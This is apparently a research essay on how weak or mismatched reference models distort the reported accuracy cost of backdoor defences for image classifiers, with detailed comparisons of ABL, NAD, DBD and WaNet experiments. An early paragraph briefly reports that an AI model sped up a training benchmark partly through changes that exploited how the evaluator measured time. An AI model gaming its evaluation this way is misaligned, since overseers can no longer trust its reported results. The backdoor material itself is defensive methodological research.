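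By 2024, Jordan's network, with only about two million parameters, could reach 94% accuracy after 3.29 seconds of training on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Slightly larger versions reached 95% in 10.4 seconds and 96% in 46.3. For these figures, Jordan averaged the network's answers over six shifted or mirrored versions of each test picture, which backdoor papers do not normally do. With one version per picture, the accuracies were 93.2%, 94.4% and 95.6%. The best published results Jordan could find for ordinary ResNet-18 training, which takes about five minutes, were 95.55% without cutout and 96.01% with it.

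More recently, Fulcrum, which tests how well AI models can do AI research, gave Claude Fable 5 the fastest known program for reaching 94% accuracy. Fulcrum reported in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* that the model cut the time from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, not counting several changes that only exploited how Fulcrum measured time.

These records use carefully tuned programs, which aren't necessary for training a sound reference model. If an ordinary ResNet-18 takes five minutes to train, training time is a poor excuse for an unprotected model with 87% accuracy.

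### Why attack researchers leave augmentation out

A better excuse for leaving out augmentation is that it can make the attack fail. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four attacks in set-ups close to those of the original papers, then added normalisation and augmentation to the training and used SGD throughout. They ran 100 trials per test, with randomly chosen images and classes, and measured the share of trials in which the attack worked.

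Two of the four attacks were backdoors. The clean-label attack distorts pictures of the target class so that they are hard to recognise, then adds a patch, so that the network is more likely to rely on the patch. Its success rate fell from 86% to 1%. The hidden-trigger attack alters pictures so that they look normal but produce almost the same internal activity in the network as pictures with the patch. Its success rate fell from 69% to 11%.

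The other two attacks make the network misclassify one chosen picture and need no trigger. Feature collision alters training pictures so that the network represents them almost exactly as it represents the chosen picture. Its success rate fell from 92% to 51%. Convex polytope surrounds the chosen picture's representation with those of several poisoned pictures. Its success rate fell from 88% to 19.09% according to the paper's main text, or to 12% according to its appendix.

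The hidden-trigger result is the best evidence of augmentation's own effect, because that attack's original set-up already included normalisation and SGD. For feature collision, the optimiser changed too, but this does not seem to explain the fall in attack success. With normalisation and augmentation, success was 42% under the original Adam optimiser, lower than the 51% under SGD.

Random crops can cut off some or all of a small patch. Suppose the trigger is a 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner of a picture, where the clean-label attack puts it. Of the 81 possible crops, only 25 contain the whole patch, and 32 contain none of it. Mirroring then moves whatever is left to the other side half the time. The whole trigger therefore appears only about 31% of the times a poisoned picture is used in training, and rarely in exactly the same place.

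Attacks without a patch can depend just as much on exact pixels. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image at test time, the success rate of the feature collision attack fell from 92% to 7%. Training on shifted and mirrored images also changes how a network represents images, so the attacker's small changes may no longer have the intended effect.

Mixup makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels. By the end of ordinary training, their network had fitted almost all of these labels, and its test error was 16.6%. With strong mixup, it failed to fit 86% of them, and its test error fell to 6.4%. Many backdoor attacks also rely on wrong labels, although a shared trigger makes those labels easier to learn than random ones. Some researchers have used CutMix, which also mixes labels, as a backdoor defence.

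Augmentation thus creates a trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success in backdoor experiments. In the hidden-trigger test, one type of network reached 77.35% clean accuracy without augmentation, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. With augmentation, clean accuracy rose to 84.30%, but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. A defence paper needs an attack that works, because removing a backdoor that rarely works proves little. Dropping augmentation to strengthen the attack, as Li, Koren and colleagues did in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, lowers the reference model's clean accuracy.

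### Augmentation during the defence

Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, tested augmentation in both the unprotected models and the defences. Their defence, MCLDef, reconstructs a likely trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, then trains the model to represent pictures with that trigger the same way as the clean versions. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, they used crops and flips in the defences but trained the unprotected WideResNet-16-1 models without augmentation, to avoid what they called side effects.

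They ran the defences again without augmentation to see how much the defences depended on it. One of their attacks was Trojan, which puts a 3-by-3 pattern in the corner of 10% of the training pictures and changes their labels. NAD reduced Trojan's success rate from 99.38% to 5.14% with augmentation, but only to 91.08% without it. Against Sig, a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes across the whole picture, NAD left the success rate at 6.81% with augmentation and 84.32% without it.

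The accuracy column would not have shown this difference. After NAD, the Sig model's clean accuracy was 81.79% with augmentation and 81.43% without. If the 2,500 clean images are not augmented, the network may fit them so quickly that its parameters barely change and the backdoor survives.

Some defences depend less on augmentation. I-BAU left the Sig attack's success rate at 72.51% with augmentation and 75.39% without it, and MCLDef worked well either way. A paper that ran NAD without augmentation could therefore make its own method look much better by comparison, even if its unprotected model was sound.

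### What happens when the reference gets augmentation too

Yue and colleagues also retrained the unprotected models with crops and flips. The Trojan model's clean accuracy rose from 82.84% to 90.09%, while attack success stayed above 99%. They also doubled the training from 50 to 100 epochs, so the 7.25-point gain cannot be attributed to augmentation alone. The defences used augmentation, as before. Their accuracy losses against Trojan, in percentage points, changed as follows.

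| Defence | Cost with the 82.84% reference | Cost with the 90.09% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.91 | 8.40 |
| NAD | 1.64 | 6.45 |
| I-BAU | 2.79 | 4.21 |
| Neural Cleanse | 3.23 | 9.12 |
| MCLDef | 0.80 | 3.09 |

Every defence appeared to lose more accuracy when compared with the stronger reference, but the increases varied widely. Fine-tuning's accuracy loss grew by 6.49 points because the defended model's accuracy rose only from 80.93% to 81.69%. Fine-tuning started with a learning rate of 0.1, as high as at the start of the original training. This probably erased much of what the better model had learned from the full dataset, and 2,500 images were not enough to restore it. I-BAU kept most of the improvement and moved from the fourth-smallest accuracy loss to the second-smallest.

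The stronger reference did not always increase the measured accuracy loss. On the clean-label backdoor attack, I-BAU's accuracy loss fell from 4.29 to 3.62 points when the unprotected model's accuracy rose from 86.44% to 90.56%. Yue and colleagues had also moved that attack's trigger to the centre of the image, where random crops could not cut it off, so the two tests differ in more than the unprotected model's accuracy.

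These results suggest that researchers don't always have to choose between a strong attack and a sound reference. With augmentation, the clean-label attack succeeded 98.18% of the time and Sig 97.87%. Both poisoned 8% of the data, or 4,000 pictures, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues' clean-label attack used 500. Poisoning more pictures and using triggers that survive cropping may be enough to keep an attack working under an ordinary training recipe. The choice is harder to avoid for attacks meant to work with very little poisoned data.

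Yue and colleagues state in their abstract that MCLDef lowers accuracy by less than 2% in most cases. That is true of their main results, which include a 0.80-point loss against Trojan. With the stronger reference, the loss was 3.09 points, nearly four times as large, even though the defended model's accuracy had risen from 82.04% to 87.00%.

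## Defended models trained under better conditions than their reference

Repair methods such as NAD start from the unprotected model, so its weaknesses affect them too. A defence that acts during training starts with a new network and uses a training recipe chosen by its designers. If that recipe is better than the one used for the unprotected model, the defended model gains accuracy unrelated to the backdoor. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is a good example because its paper describes both recipes and other researchers later retested it.

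### How anti-backdoor learning works

Li and colleagues based ABL on the observation that networks learn poisoned pictures much faster than ordinary ones. In six of the nine attacks they tracked, the training loss on poisoned pictures, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, was almost zero after two epochs.

ABL first trains for 20 epochs with a modified loss. For a picture whose ordinary loss is ℓ, it minimises

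sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

with the threshold γ set to 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once ℓ falls below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps ordinary pictures near the threshold, but poisoned pictures drop so fast that many end up well below it. ABL then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which is 500 on CIFAR-10. In a BadNets test, all 500 came from the attacker. Without the threshold, only 26% did.

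In its final stage, ABL minimises

(average loss on the other pictures) − (average loss on the 500).

Because of the minus sign, training makes the network worse at matching the isolated pictures to their false labels. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

The main text describes only these two stages, but the appendix adds a third between them. After isolating the 500 pictures, ABL trains on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy, then unlearns for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. During those 60 epochs it uses random crops, mirror images and cutout, which Li and colleagues say "can help improve clean accuracy". Their unprotected models also trained for 100 epochs, but without augmentation.

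### One defended model and two references

Li and colleagues trained a WideResNet-16-1 on data containing BadNets poison. Its clean accuracy was 85.43% without protection and 86.11% with ABL, compared with 89.12% for the same network trained on clean data. ABL's accuracy was therefore 0.68 points above the unprotected model's but 3.01 below the clean model's. Averaged over ten attacks, ABL's accuracy was 84.76%, which is 1.21 points above the unprotected average and 4.36 below the clean model's accuracy.

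On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, whether ABL appeared to gain or lose accuracy also depended on the reference. Its accuracy averaged 1.34 points above that of the unprotected models but 3.06 points below that of the clean model. On GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, ABL lost accuracy against both references. The unprotected models already averaged 96.80% on that dataset, which left little room for a gain.

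According to the paper's abstract, ABL models perform as well as models trained on clean data. The CIFAR-10 results support this for the clean-label attack (89.03%) and roughly for Sig (88.27%), but an average loss of 4.36 points is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) also used a clean model as the baseline in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, and judged existing defences to be far less accurate.

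Li and colleagues do not say whether they used augmentation for the clean model, but their other results suggest that they trained it with a better recipe than the unprotected models. When they poisoned only 1% of the data, or 500 pictures, the six unprotected models had accuracies between 82.15% and 85.56%, at least 3.56 points below the clean model. Poisoning so little data should not lower accuracy that much. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), raising the share of BadNets pictures from 0.1% to 1% lowered accuracy only from 93.61% to 93.14%.

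If the clean model was trained with augmentation, it is a fairer reference for ABL than the unprotected model, and the 3.01-point loss is the better estimate. If it was trained without augmentation, even 3.01 points is probably too low.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

Another test by Li and colleagues helps separate the effect of unlearning from that of the extra training. They took models that were already trained and backdoored, used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger from 500 clean images, and then applied only ABL's unlearning step. These models never had the 60 epochs of training with augmentation. The table shows the change in their clean accuracy, in percentage points, next to the change under the full ABL procedure.

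| Attack | Unprotected accuracy | Change with full ABL | Change with unlearning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.43% | +0.68 | −0.05 |
| Trojan | 82.14% | +5.32 | −2.36 |
| Blended | 84.51% | −0.45 | −1.40 |
| Sig | 84.16% | +4.11 | −3.63 |

Unlearning alone lowered accuracy in all four cases, while full ABL raised it in three. This suggests that the gains came from the 60 epochs of augmented training, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training because the two procedures also differ in how they find what to unlearn.

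Nobody seems to have trained Li and colleagues' unprotected models with ABL's recipe, but Yue and colleagues' results suggest roughly what would happen. The accuracy of their Trojan model, which used the same network but a different version of the attack, rose from close to Li and colleagues' 82.14% to 90.09% with crops, flips and more epochs. Against that reference, ABL's 87.46% would be a loss of 2.63 points instead of a gain of 5.32. This probably overstates the loss slightly, since Yue and colleagues used augmentation for all 100 epochs and ABL only for 60.

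The mismatch also affects how ABL compares with other defences. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy was 4.39 points higher than NAD's, which Li and colleagues present as an advantage of their method. A weak reference would not distort this comparison if both defences started from it, but only NAD did. NAD had to start from a model trained without augmentation and fine-tune it for 10 epochs on 5% of the data, whereas ABL trained for 60 epochs with augmentation on the whole dataset.

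On clean data, NAD started from the 89.12% model and finished at 88.18%, only 0.23 points below ABL's 88.41%. Removing a backdoor may reduce NAD's accuracy somewhat, but the weak starting models probably explain much of the wider gap on poisoned data. ABL does have the practical advantage of needing no trusted clean images.

### Later tests of ABL

Other researchers got much worse results with ABL. The table compares clean accuracy in four BadNets tests on CIFAR-10, all with 10% of the training data poisoned.

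| Test | Network | Unprotected | After ABL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 85.43% | 86.11% | +0.68 |
| Wu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.32% | 82.96% | −8.36 |
| Zhu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.82% | 80.10% | −11.72 |
| Xu and colleagues, average of 11 seeds | PreAct-ResNet18 | 91.7% | 82.3% | −9.4 |

The stronger references explain only part of this. If Li and colleagues had compared ABL with their clean model, its BadNets result would have been 3.69 points worse, still a much smaller loss than in the later tests. The reference also has no effect on the defended model's own accuracy. ABL reached 86.11% on the small WideResNet but only 80% to 83% on the larger PreAct-ResNet18, which is normally more accurate, so something in the defence's own training must have gone worse.

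The settings may be responsible. In their 2022 tests, Wu and colleagues used an unlearning rate of 0.0005, five times the rate in the ABL paper, and a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001. A higher unlearning rate is risky because the loss has no upper limit. Training can keep raising the loss on the isolated images long after the trigger has stopped working, and damage the rest of what the network has learned.

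ABL's accuracy also depends on the threshold γ. When Wu and colleagues shrank the BadNets trigger to one pixel, ABL left 83.66% accuracy with γ = 0.9 but only 10.00%, no better than guessing, with γ = 1.3. They did not search for the best settings for each method, partly because of the computation required. They also argued that users have no reliable way to find such settings, so a method's sensitivity to its settings should count against it. That is reasonable for judging practical use, but it means their results do not show ABL at its best.

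ABL's largest accuracy loss in Zhu and colleagues' tests was 47.5 points, from 91.89% to 44.39%, against a version of BadNets in which the trigger changes every class into a different one. ABL was not designed for this attack, because it relies on the backdoor having a single target class. According to Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench's later results contain the same figure, but this is weak independent support because the two papers share several authors.

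ABL also did badly against attacks with one target class. It lost an average of 25.73 points across the ten attacks Zhu and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues had reported gains of 5.32 points against Trojan and 4.11 against Sig, but Zhu and colleagues found losses of 22.77 and 36.43 points.

The results on clean data differ even more. Under ABL, Li and colleagues' clean model lost 0.71 points of accuracy, falling from 89.12% to 88.41%, while Xu and colleagues' never-poisoned BadNets twins lost an average of 33.2 points. Across several attacks, ABL ruined 41 of the 50 twins, which Xu and colleagues treat as a failure of the method rather than an ordinary loss of accuracy.

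ABL sets aside 1% of the data whether or not it contains any poison. The twins had at most ten poisoned pictures, so at least 490 of the 500 that ABL unlearned were ordinary. This may explain why the twins lost more accuracy than the poisoned models, but it does not explain why Li and colleagues' clean model lost so little, since that model also unlearned 500 ordinary pictures. Differences in architecture, settings or software are more likely causes.

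Neither set of results therefore gives a reliable general figure for how much ABL reduces accuracy. In the original paper, the weak reference made what was probably a loss of a few points look like a small gain, and the later losses of 8 points or more are mostly a separate problem.

### When the poison damages the reference

A reference can also be weak because the attack lowered its accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured this for BadNets at five poisoning rates, using the same training recipe for each. Clean accuracy fell from 93.61% with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 91.32% with 10%. With the Blended attack, it fell only from 93.80% to 93.47%.

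Cropping may explain the difference. Random crops completely remove a 3-by-3 corner trigger like theirs about 40% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 10%, close to 2,000 pictures in each epoch would have no trigger and be ordinary mislabelled pictures. Blended's trigger covers the whole picture, so some of it survives every crop.

When Li and colleagues raised the share of BadNets images to 50%, the accuracy of their unprotected model fell from 85.43% to 75.31%. With ABL, accuracy was 70.52%, which is 4.79 points below the unprotected model but 18.60 points below the clean one. A table that lists only the smaller figure greatly understates how much accuracy the defended model has lost.

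In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues reported the opposite result. Their defence, which was augmentation itself, greatly raised accuracy. To poison CIFAR-10, they added a 4-by-4 patch to training pictures of one class and left the labels unchanged. They measured how often a ResNet-18 mistook patched pictures of another class for the class patched in training.

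In one version of the attack, every training image of the target class had the patch. The unprotected model had a clean accuracy of 85%, and the attack always succeeded. Training with CutMix raised accuracy to 94% and lowered attack success to 36%. The abstract presents this as a 9% increase in accuracy.

The unprotected model was so inaccurate because the patch identified the target class perfectly during training. If that class was frogs, for example, the network could recognise every frog by the patch without learning what a frog looks like. It would then get most of the frogs in the test set wrong, because those pictures had no patches. Frogs are a tenth of the test set, so a model that gets 94% of the other nine classes right and no frogs has an accuracy of 0.9 × 94% = 84.6%, almost exactly what Borgnia and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues' clean-label models, which also lacked unaltered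 pictures of the target class, had nearly the same accuracy.

CutMix sometimes covers or cuts up the patch, so the network has to learn from the frog itself. Borgnia and colleagues give the same explanation for the higher accuracy. Mixup fades the patch but leaves it in place, and with mixup accuracy stayed at 85% and the attack still always succeeded. The nine points therefore came from recovering a lost class rather than from a general benefit of strong augmentation.

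In the other version of the attack, only 10% of the target class had the patch, so the network still trained on 4,500 unaltered pictures of that class. Accuracy was 94% without CutMix and 95% with it. These figures are rounded to whole percentages, so the real gain could be between almost nothing and almost two points. Attack success fell from 57% to 23% with CutMix.

The nine-point gain is real for someone whose data has a patch on every picture of a class. It is a poor guide to what CutMix would do for other users, whose reference would be closer to 94%. The heavier attack probably still did some harm, since the CutMix model was about a point less accurate than under the lighter attack.

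### Strong augmentation with an undamaged reference

Borgnia and colleagues also tested augmentation against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training pictures so that a model trained on them misclassifies one chosen picture, with no trigger needed. In this test the attacker altered only 1% of the data and left the labels correct, so the attack should have done little harm to clean accuracy. The baseline used crops and flips.

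The comparison included differentially private training (DP-SGD), which limits the effect of any single image and adds noise to each training step. It also included MaxUp, which makes several versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. In the adaptive attack, the attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same defence.

| Training | Basic attack success | Adaptive attack success | Clean accuracy |
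|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

None of the defences raised accuracy this time. Mixup lowered it by 0.58 points, much less than the 10.46 points for DP-SGD with more noise, but the basic attack still succeeded in 45% of runs. The two augmentations that cut the attack's success to 5% lowered accuracy by 4.63 and 6.03 points. The paper's title promises protection without an accuracy trade-off. That description fits only the milder augmentations here, which gave only partial protection.

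The baseline looks weak, since Schwarzschild et al. and DeVries and Taylor both got a ResNet-18 to about 95% accuracy with crops and flips. Short training is one possible cause, but Borgnia et al. do not report how many epochs the baseline was trained for. Mixup and cutout raised accuracy in other researchers' longer runs, while Jordan found that cutout lowered it in 10-epoch runs.

If short training is the cause, it probably made the milder augmentations look slightly worse than they are, because the defended models were also undertrained and strong augmentation usually needs more epochs to help. A weak reference makes a defence look better only if the defended model does not share the weakness.

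### Defences that add training without labels

Some newer defences change the training procedure much more than ABL does. Decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD, 2022) begins with self-supervised learning, in which the network learns from pictures without their labels. An attacker's false labels have no effect at this stage, so the network is less likely to group pictures with the same trigger together.

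DBD then trains a classifier on top of what the network has learned. Poisoned pictures now tend to have a high loss, because their labels do not match what they show. DBD discards the labels of the suspicious pictures and continues with semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled pictures. ABL, by contrast, looks for pictures with a low loss, because its network has already learned the trigger.

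In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, DBD had 100 epochs of self-supervised learning and 10 of warm-up before its semi-supervised stage began, while the unprotected reference had only 100 epochs of ordinary training. Comparing their accuracy therefore measures the combined effect of resisting the backdoor and using a much longer, quite different training recipe.

More training could raise DBD's accuracy, but discarding correct labels could lower it, so the net effect on its reported accuracy loss is unclear. Wu and colleagues' reference model had no self-supervised start. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving an undefended model the same start as DBD and then training it on all the labels, including the false ones.

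*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes its method, ASD, as resembling DBD in that both try to purify suspected images, whereas ABL unlearns them. Measuring how much accuracy any defence of this kind loses requires a reference model with the same additional training.

Batch size can differ as well as training length. Wu and colleagues' general settings use batches of 128 images for attacks and 256 for defences. With these settings, a defence that filters the data and retrains from scratch makes about half as many parameter updates per epoch as the unprotected model did, which could put the defence at a disadvantage.

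### The case for judging the whole package

One could argue that the accuracy of the whole procedure should count, because that is what a user will deploy. The 60 augmented epochs are part of ABL, so anyone who runs ABL benefits from them. For a user whose only alternative is the unprotected recipe, the 0.68-point gain on BadNets is the right figure.

Training without augmentation is rarely the only alternative to ABL, because anyone who can run ABL controls the training and can turn on augmentation without it. For this user, the accuracy lost by using ABL is the gap between it and ordinary augmented training. ABL's gain over a model trained without augmentation comes mostly from the augmentation, which is available to everyone.

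Li and colleagues left augmentation out to keep their attacks strong. On CIFAR-10, eight of the ten attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time and the other two about 90% of the time, so ABL was tested on working backdoors. This justifies using the unaugmented models as the reference for attack success, but they need not be the reference for accuracy too. A paper could report attack success against the strongest attack and compare accuracy with that of an undefended model trained with the defence's settings.

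The objection about mismatched recipes does not apply to Borgnia and colleagues in the same way. Augmentation was the defence they were testing, so the reference had to be trained without it. Their nine-point gain is misleading because the reference was damaged, and it would still be misleading if the recipes were otherwise identical.

Whole packages should also be compared with simpler ones. Li and colleagues removed the 20% of images that looked most suspicious and retrained the network from scratch. Against BadNets, this gave 86.02% clean accuracy, 0.09 points below ABL, but the attack success rate was 11.21%, compared with 3.04% for ABL. When they removed only 1% of the images, the retrained network had 85.24% clean accuracy and the attack still succeeded every time. In these tests, ABL's advantage was removing the backdoor after finding only a small part of the poison, which is a better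 argument for the method than its gain in accuracy.

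## Reference models whose learning rate never decays

Yue and colleagues strengthened their unprotected models by adding augmentation and doubling the number of epochs together, so the effect of each is unknown. Xu and colleagues isolated a single factor in BackdoorBench, where the learning-rate schedule for three attacks leaves the unprotected model under-trained. They could make a defence's accuracy gain appear or disappear by changing only the schedule.

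### Schedules written for longer runs

BackdoorBench trains most of its unprotected CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs with cosine annealing. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, it instead uses a step schedule that divides the learning rate by ten after epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. A 100-epoch run ends before the first reduction takes effect, so the learning rate stays at 0.01 throughout.

The learning-rate steps suit the longer training runs in the code that the attacks' inventors released. That code trains WaNet and BPP for 1,000 epochs and Input-Aware for 600, so the rate first falls after a tenth or a sixth of the run. BackdoorBench kept the steps but shortened the training. Of the sixteen attacks whose settings Xu and colleagues read, only these three finish training before their first step. LIRA also has its own step schedule, but its first step comes at epoch 50, so its learning rate does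 decay.

Two other toolkits do decay the learning rate. BackdoorBox lowers it after epochs 150 and 180 of a 200-epoch run for WaNet, BadNets and Blended, and backdoor-toolbox lowers it after epochs 50 and 75 of 100. The attack recipe in TrojanZoo's documentation continues training an already trained network for 50 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01, so its poisoned models also finish without decay.

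### The two-by-two experiment

WaNet differs from BadNets in its trigger, training procedure and learning-rate schedule, and any of these might explain why defences seem to improve WaNet models. To separate the schedule's effect from the others, Xu and colleagues tested both attacks under both schedules. They deleted the step schedule from WaNet's settings, which returned it to cosine annealing, and added the same step schedule to BadNets.

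For each of the four combinations, they trained eleven poisoned models and eleven never-poisoned twins, using a different random seed for each pair. They then ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on all the models. The poisoning rate was 10%, and each defence had access to clean images amounting to 5% of the training data.

Before running the two swapped combinations, they recorded a 75% chance that annealing would turn WaNet's tare positive for all three defences, and a 70% chance that removing it would turn BadNets's tare negative. They said they would withdraw their explanation if neither tare changed sign. They already knew the results for the two standard combinations. They also kept the dated file of predictions themselves instead of registering it externally, so readers have to trust the date.

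The table shows the twins' accuracy before any defence and their tare in percentage points. The last column gives the average across the three defences, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Attack and schedule | Twin accuracy | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, constant rate (standard) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 (−2.18 to −1.50) |
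| WaNet, cosine | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 (+0.70 to +0.87) |
| BadNets, cosine (standard) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 (+0.42 to +0.59) |
| BadNets, constant rate | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 (−2.40 to −1.76) |

The defences raise the accuracy of models that have no working backdoor when those models were trained without learning-rate annealing, and lower it when they were trained with annealing. This pattern held in 131 of the 132 results, which cover eleven seeds, three defences and four combinations. The exception is one annealed BadNets twin that gained 0.03 points from fine-tuning.

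Annealing raised the WaNet twins' starting accuracy by 2.68 points and their tare by 2.62. Removing it from BadNets lowered starting accuracy and tare by 2.62 and 2.58 points respectively. Almost all of the change in tare therefore comes from the change in starting accuracy, as expected from defences that bring models to about the same accuracy wherever they start.

The BadNets half of the experiment rules out an explanation specific to WaNet. BadNets uses ordinary training, and it showed the same false gain once its learning rate stopped falling. If Xu and colleagues had annealed only WaNet, the result might have come from an interaction with that attack's unusual training procedure.

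### Published costs on poisoned WaNet models

Benchmarks publish the accuracy loss for poisoned models but not for their twins. On the poisoned WaNet models, the three defences appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 3.07 points (2.73 to 3.42) with a constant learning rate. With annealing, the average gain was 0.25 points (−0.16 to +0.66), which is hard to distinguish from zero.

With annealing, the defences clearly lowered the twins' accuracy, but not that of the poisoned WaNet models. Poisoning had already lowered those models' accuracy to an average of 92.69%, about a point and a half below their twins, so the defences still had some accuracy to restore. The schedule mainly changed the defences' effect on the twins. The interaction with poisoning was −1.30 points with a constant rate and −1.03 with annealing, which are too close to tell apart with this many seeds.

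Annealing also improved the attack. The unprotected WaNet model's clean accuracy rose from 90.05% to 92.69%, and the attack reached a success rate of at least 90% with all eleven seeds, compared with eight of eleven at a constant rate. In the other three constant-rate runs, the success rate was 37%, 64% and 75%, although clean accuracy looked normal. Wu and colleagues used a single seed for the main results in their 2022 benchmark. With one WaNet model trained at a constant rate, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of testing a defence against a backdoor that the model never fully learned.

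### Annealing and backdoor removal

The schedule affected security as well as accuracy. Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if attack success after the defence was 5% or less. With annealing, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 cases. Without annealing, they removed it in only 15 of 33, and attack success after a defence was as high as 65.5%. The difference was much smaller for WaNet, which they removed in all 33 cases with annealing and in 21 of 24 without it, counting only the models in which the attack had taken hold.

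An under-trained BadNets model therefore makes these defences look better on accuracy and worse on security. When BadNets was trained without learning-rate decay, fine-tuning's average DER fell from 96.3% to 85.9%, and fine-tuning dropped from third to last among eight defences. The reference accuracy cancels out when researchers compare defences on the same attack, but a change in which backdoors survive still affects the comparison.

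Xu and colleagues found a similar dependence on training in their own code. Fine-tuning with BackdoorBench's settings reduced average attack success to 1.5% on BackdoorBench's BadNets models but only to 36.9% on their own. Their models had trained for 40 epochs from a starting learning rate of 0.1, whereas BackdoorBench's had trained for 100 epochs from 0.01. When they rebuilt three models using 100 epochs and the lower rate, attack success after fine-tuning was 2.0%. With the lower rate alone, it was 13.2%, and fine-tuning removed the backdoor from only one of three models. A defence can therefore pass or fail depending on how the backdoored model was trained, even when the attack has the same name.

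### Why a few epochs of fine-tuning are enough

Fine-tuning may produce the gain by finishing the learning-rate annealing that the attack left out. Xu and colleagues initially explained the gain this way, then tested the explanation by fine-tuning 40 of the models from the two-by-two experiment with different learning rates and numbers of epochs.

At the benchmark's usual starting learning rate of 0.01, the unannealed WaNet twins gained 2.01 points over 100 epochs. They gained 1.52 of these in the first five epochs, while the rate was still 0.00996. Only about a quarter of the gain came during the rest of the run, when nearly all of the decay happened.

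Xu and colleagues attribute most of the effect to fine-tuning's other settings. Fine-tuning uses batches of 256 pictures instead of 128, and 2,500 clean pictures instead of the whole training set. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update, which can help a network settle much as a lower learning rate does. Five epochs on so few pictures is only about 50 updates, so the network was evidently already close to a better solution.

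The annealed WaNet twins, by contrast, lost 1.04 points in the first five epochs, then recovered almost half of that and finished 0.56 points below where they started. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 thus disturbs a well-trained network before the falling rate lets it partly recover.

Fine-tuning changed the models much less when its learning rate started at 0.0001. After 50 epochs, the average accuracies of the four groups of twins still differed by up to 1.39 points, compared with 0.23 at the usual rate. The weak starting point created a smaller false gain, but five epochs at this rate did not remove the backdoor from any of the 20 poisoned models.

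### Other attacks, datasets and software

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other attacks, a harder dataset, another network and a second toolkit, using five seeds for each combination. The harder dataset, CIFAR-100, has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Each pair of figures below gives the result for models whose learning rate never fell, then the result for annealed models.

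| Set-up | Twin accuracy | Fine-tuning tare | NAD tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP, CIFAR-10 | 91.31% → 94.10% | −2.18 → +0.55 | −2.00 → +1.11 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 65.38% → 71.39% | −4.54 → +0.34 | −4.11 → +0.45 |
| BPP, CIFAR-100 | 65.02% → 71.77% | −4.89 → +0.54 | −4.62 → +0.62 |
| Blended, CIFAR-100 | 63.36% → 70.87% | −6.00 → +0.46 | −5.72 → +0.28 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 89.41% → 92.53% | −2.30 → +2.09 | −1.92 → +2.92 |
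| WaNet, CIFAR-10, BackdoorBox | 82.83% → 91.44% | −6.10 → +0.01 | −7.23 → +0.81 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, BackdoorBox | 82.76% → 91.70% | −5.91 → +0.09 | −7.34 → +1.15 |

The false gain appears in every row and consistently disappears with annealing, but a clear loss replaces it only in some cases. Fine-tuning caused no measurable loss of accuracy on the annealed WaNet twins for CIFAR-100 or on either annealed set in BackdoorBox, and NAD caused none on the annealed CIFAR-100 WaNet twins.

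On CIFAR-100, the learning-rate schedule changed starting accuracy by six to seven and a half points, more than twice as much as on CIFAR-10. Blended was the control because BackdoorBench normally anneals its learning rate. When Xu and colleagues removed the annealing, Blended behaved as BadNets had in the original experiment. With a constant rate, WaNet implanted a working backdoor on this dataset with only one of five seeds, compared with all five after annealing. Xu and colleagues had decided beforehand to discard the published accuracy loss in such a case, so only the twins' results count for WaNet on CIFAR-100.

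BackdoorBox provides the most independent test because it has its own attacks, training code and defences. Xu and colleagues reproduced BackdoorBench's mistake in it by cutting training to 100 epochs while leaving the learning-rate drops at epochs 150 and 180. For comparison, they also trained models with the drops at epochs 50 and 75. BackdoorBox's pruning defence, which does no retraining, lowered the WaNet twins' accuracy by 3.44 points without annealing and 1.69 points with it.

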